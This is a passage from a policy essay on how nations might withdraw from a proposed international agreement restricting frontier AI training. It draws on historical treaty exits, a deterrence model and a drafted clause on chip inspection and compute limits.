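If a small importer left, the others could stop its supplies, demand its chips back and treat it like any other country outside the agreement. If a founder left, the agreement would no longer work as designed. Under the MIRI draft, an American exit would leave China alone in charge of inspections, chip transfers and amendments. Europe and Japan would still be bound, but they would surely leave too. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 handled withdrawal more sensibly, because one power's notice ended the treaty for all of them two years later. When Japan gave notice in December 1934, everyone knew that the limits would end for all the parties at the end of 1936.

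One party's withdrawal can prompt another's, even where the text does not require it. In June 2002 the United States left the treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles, after giving six months' notice. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a separate agreement to cut nuclear warheads.

In Gan's model, a government that catches another cheating resumes development if the strategic position it would recover is worth more than the extra cost and danger of racing. In Gan's example, the position is worth 1.2 and the cost and danger 0.8, so the government resumes, and the prospect of this helps deter cheating. But if the government valued survival more than three times as highly as Gan assumes, racing would no longer be worthwhile and its threat to resume would not be credible. The members most afraid of superintelligence are therefore the least able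 to deter an exit by threatening to race.

A remaining member does not have to choose between full restraint and a full race. It could raise its own cap to match what the leaver can train, keep its inspectors and research bans, and offer to lower the cap again if the leaver returned. Under the MIRI draft it could do none of this quickly. A lawful notice from China would leave the United States bound until its own 12 months had run, and obliged to surrender its own chips if it followed. A clause could correct that:

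> A Party that gives notice of withdrawal remains bound for 12 months. During that time it shall use covered chip clusters only to run approved models, give inspectors uninterrupted access to them, and have no vote on its own withdrawal. Any other Party may withdraw on the same date. If inspectors lose access to any cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents for 48 hours, any other Party may suspend the training limits for itself. AI chips and chip-making equipment imported under this Agreement remain under inspection after withdrawal, and the exporting Party may require their return.

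In 48 hours, a withdrawing party with a million chips could perform less than 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a small fraction of a frontier run. The United States could perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP in that time if it could pool all its chips, and any period long enough to rule out a broken cable would also be long enough for it to do so. The clause does not require a withdrawing party to surrender chips it made or bought at home. The United States and China would refuse such a requirement, and they would have a reason to leave without notice if withdrawing openly were ruinous.
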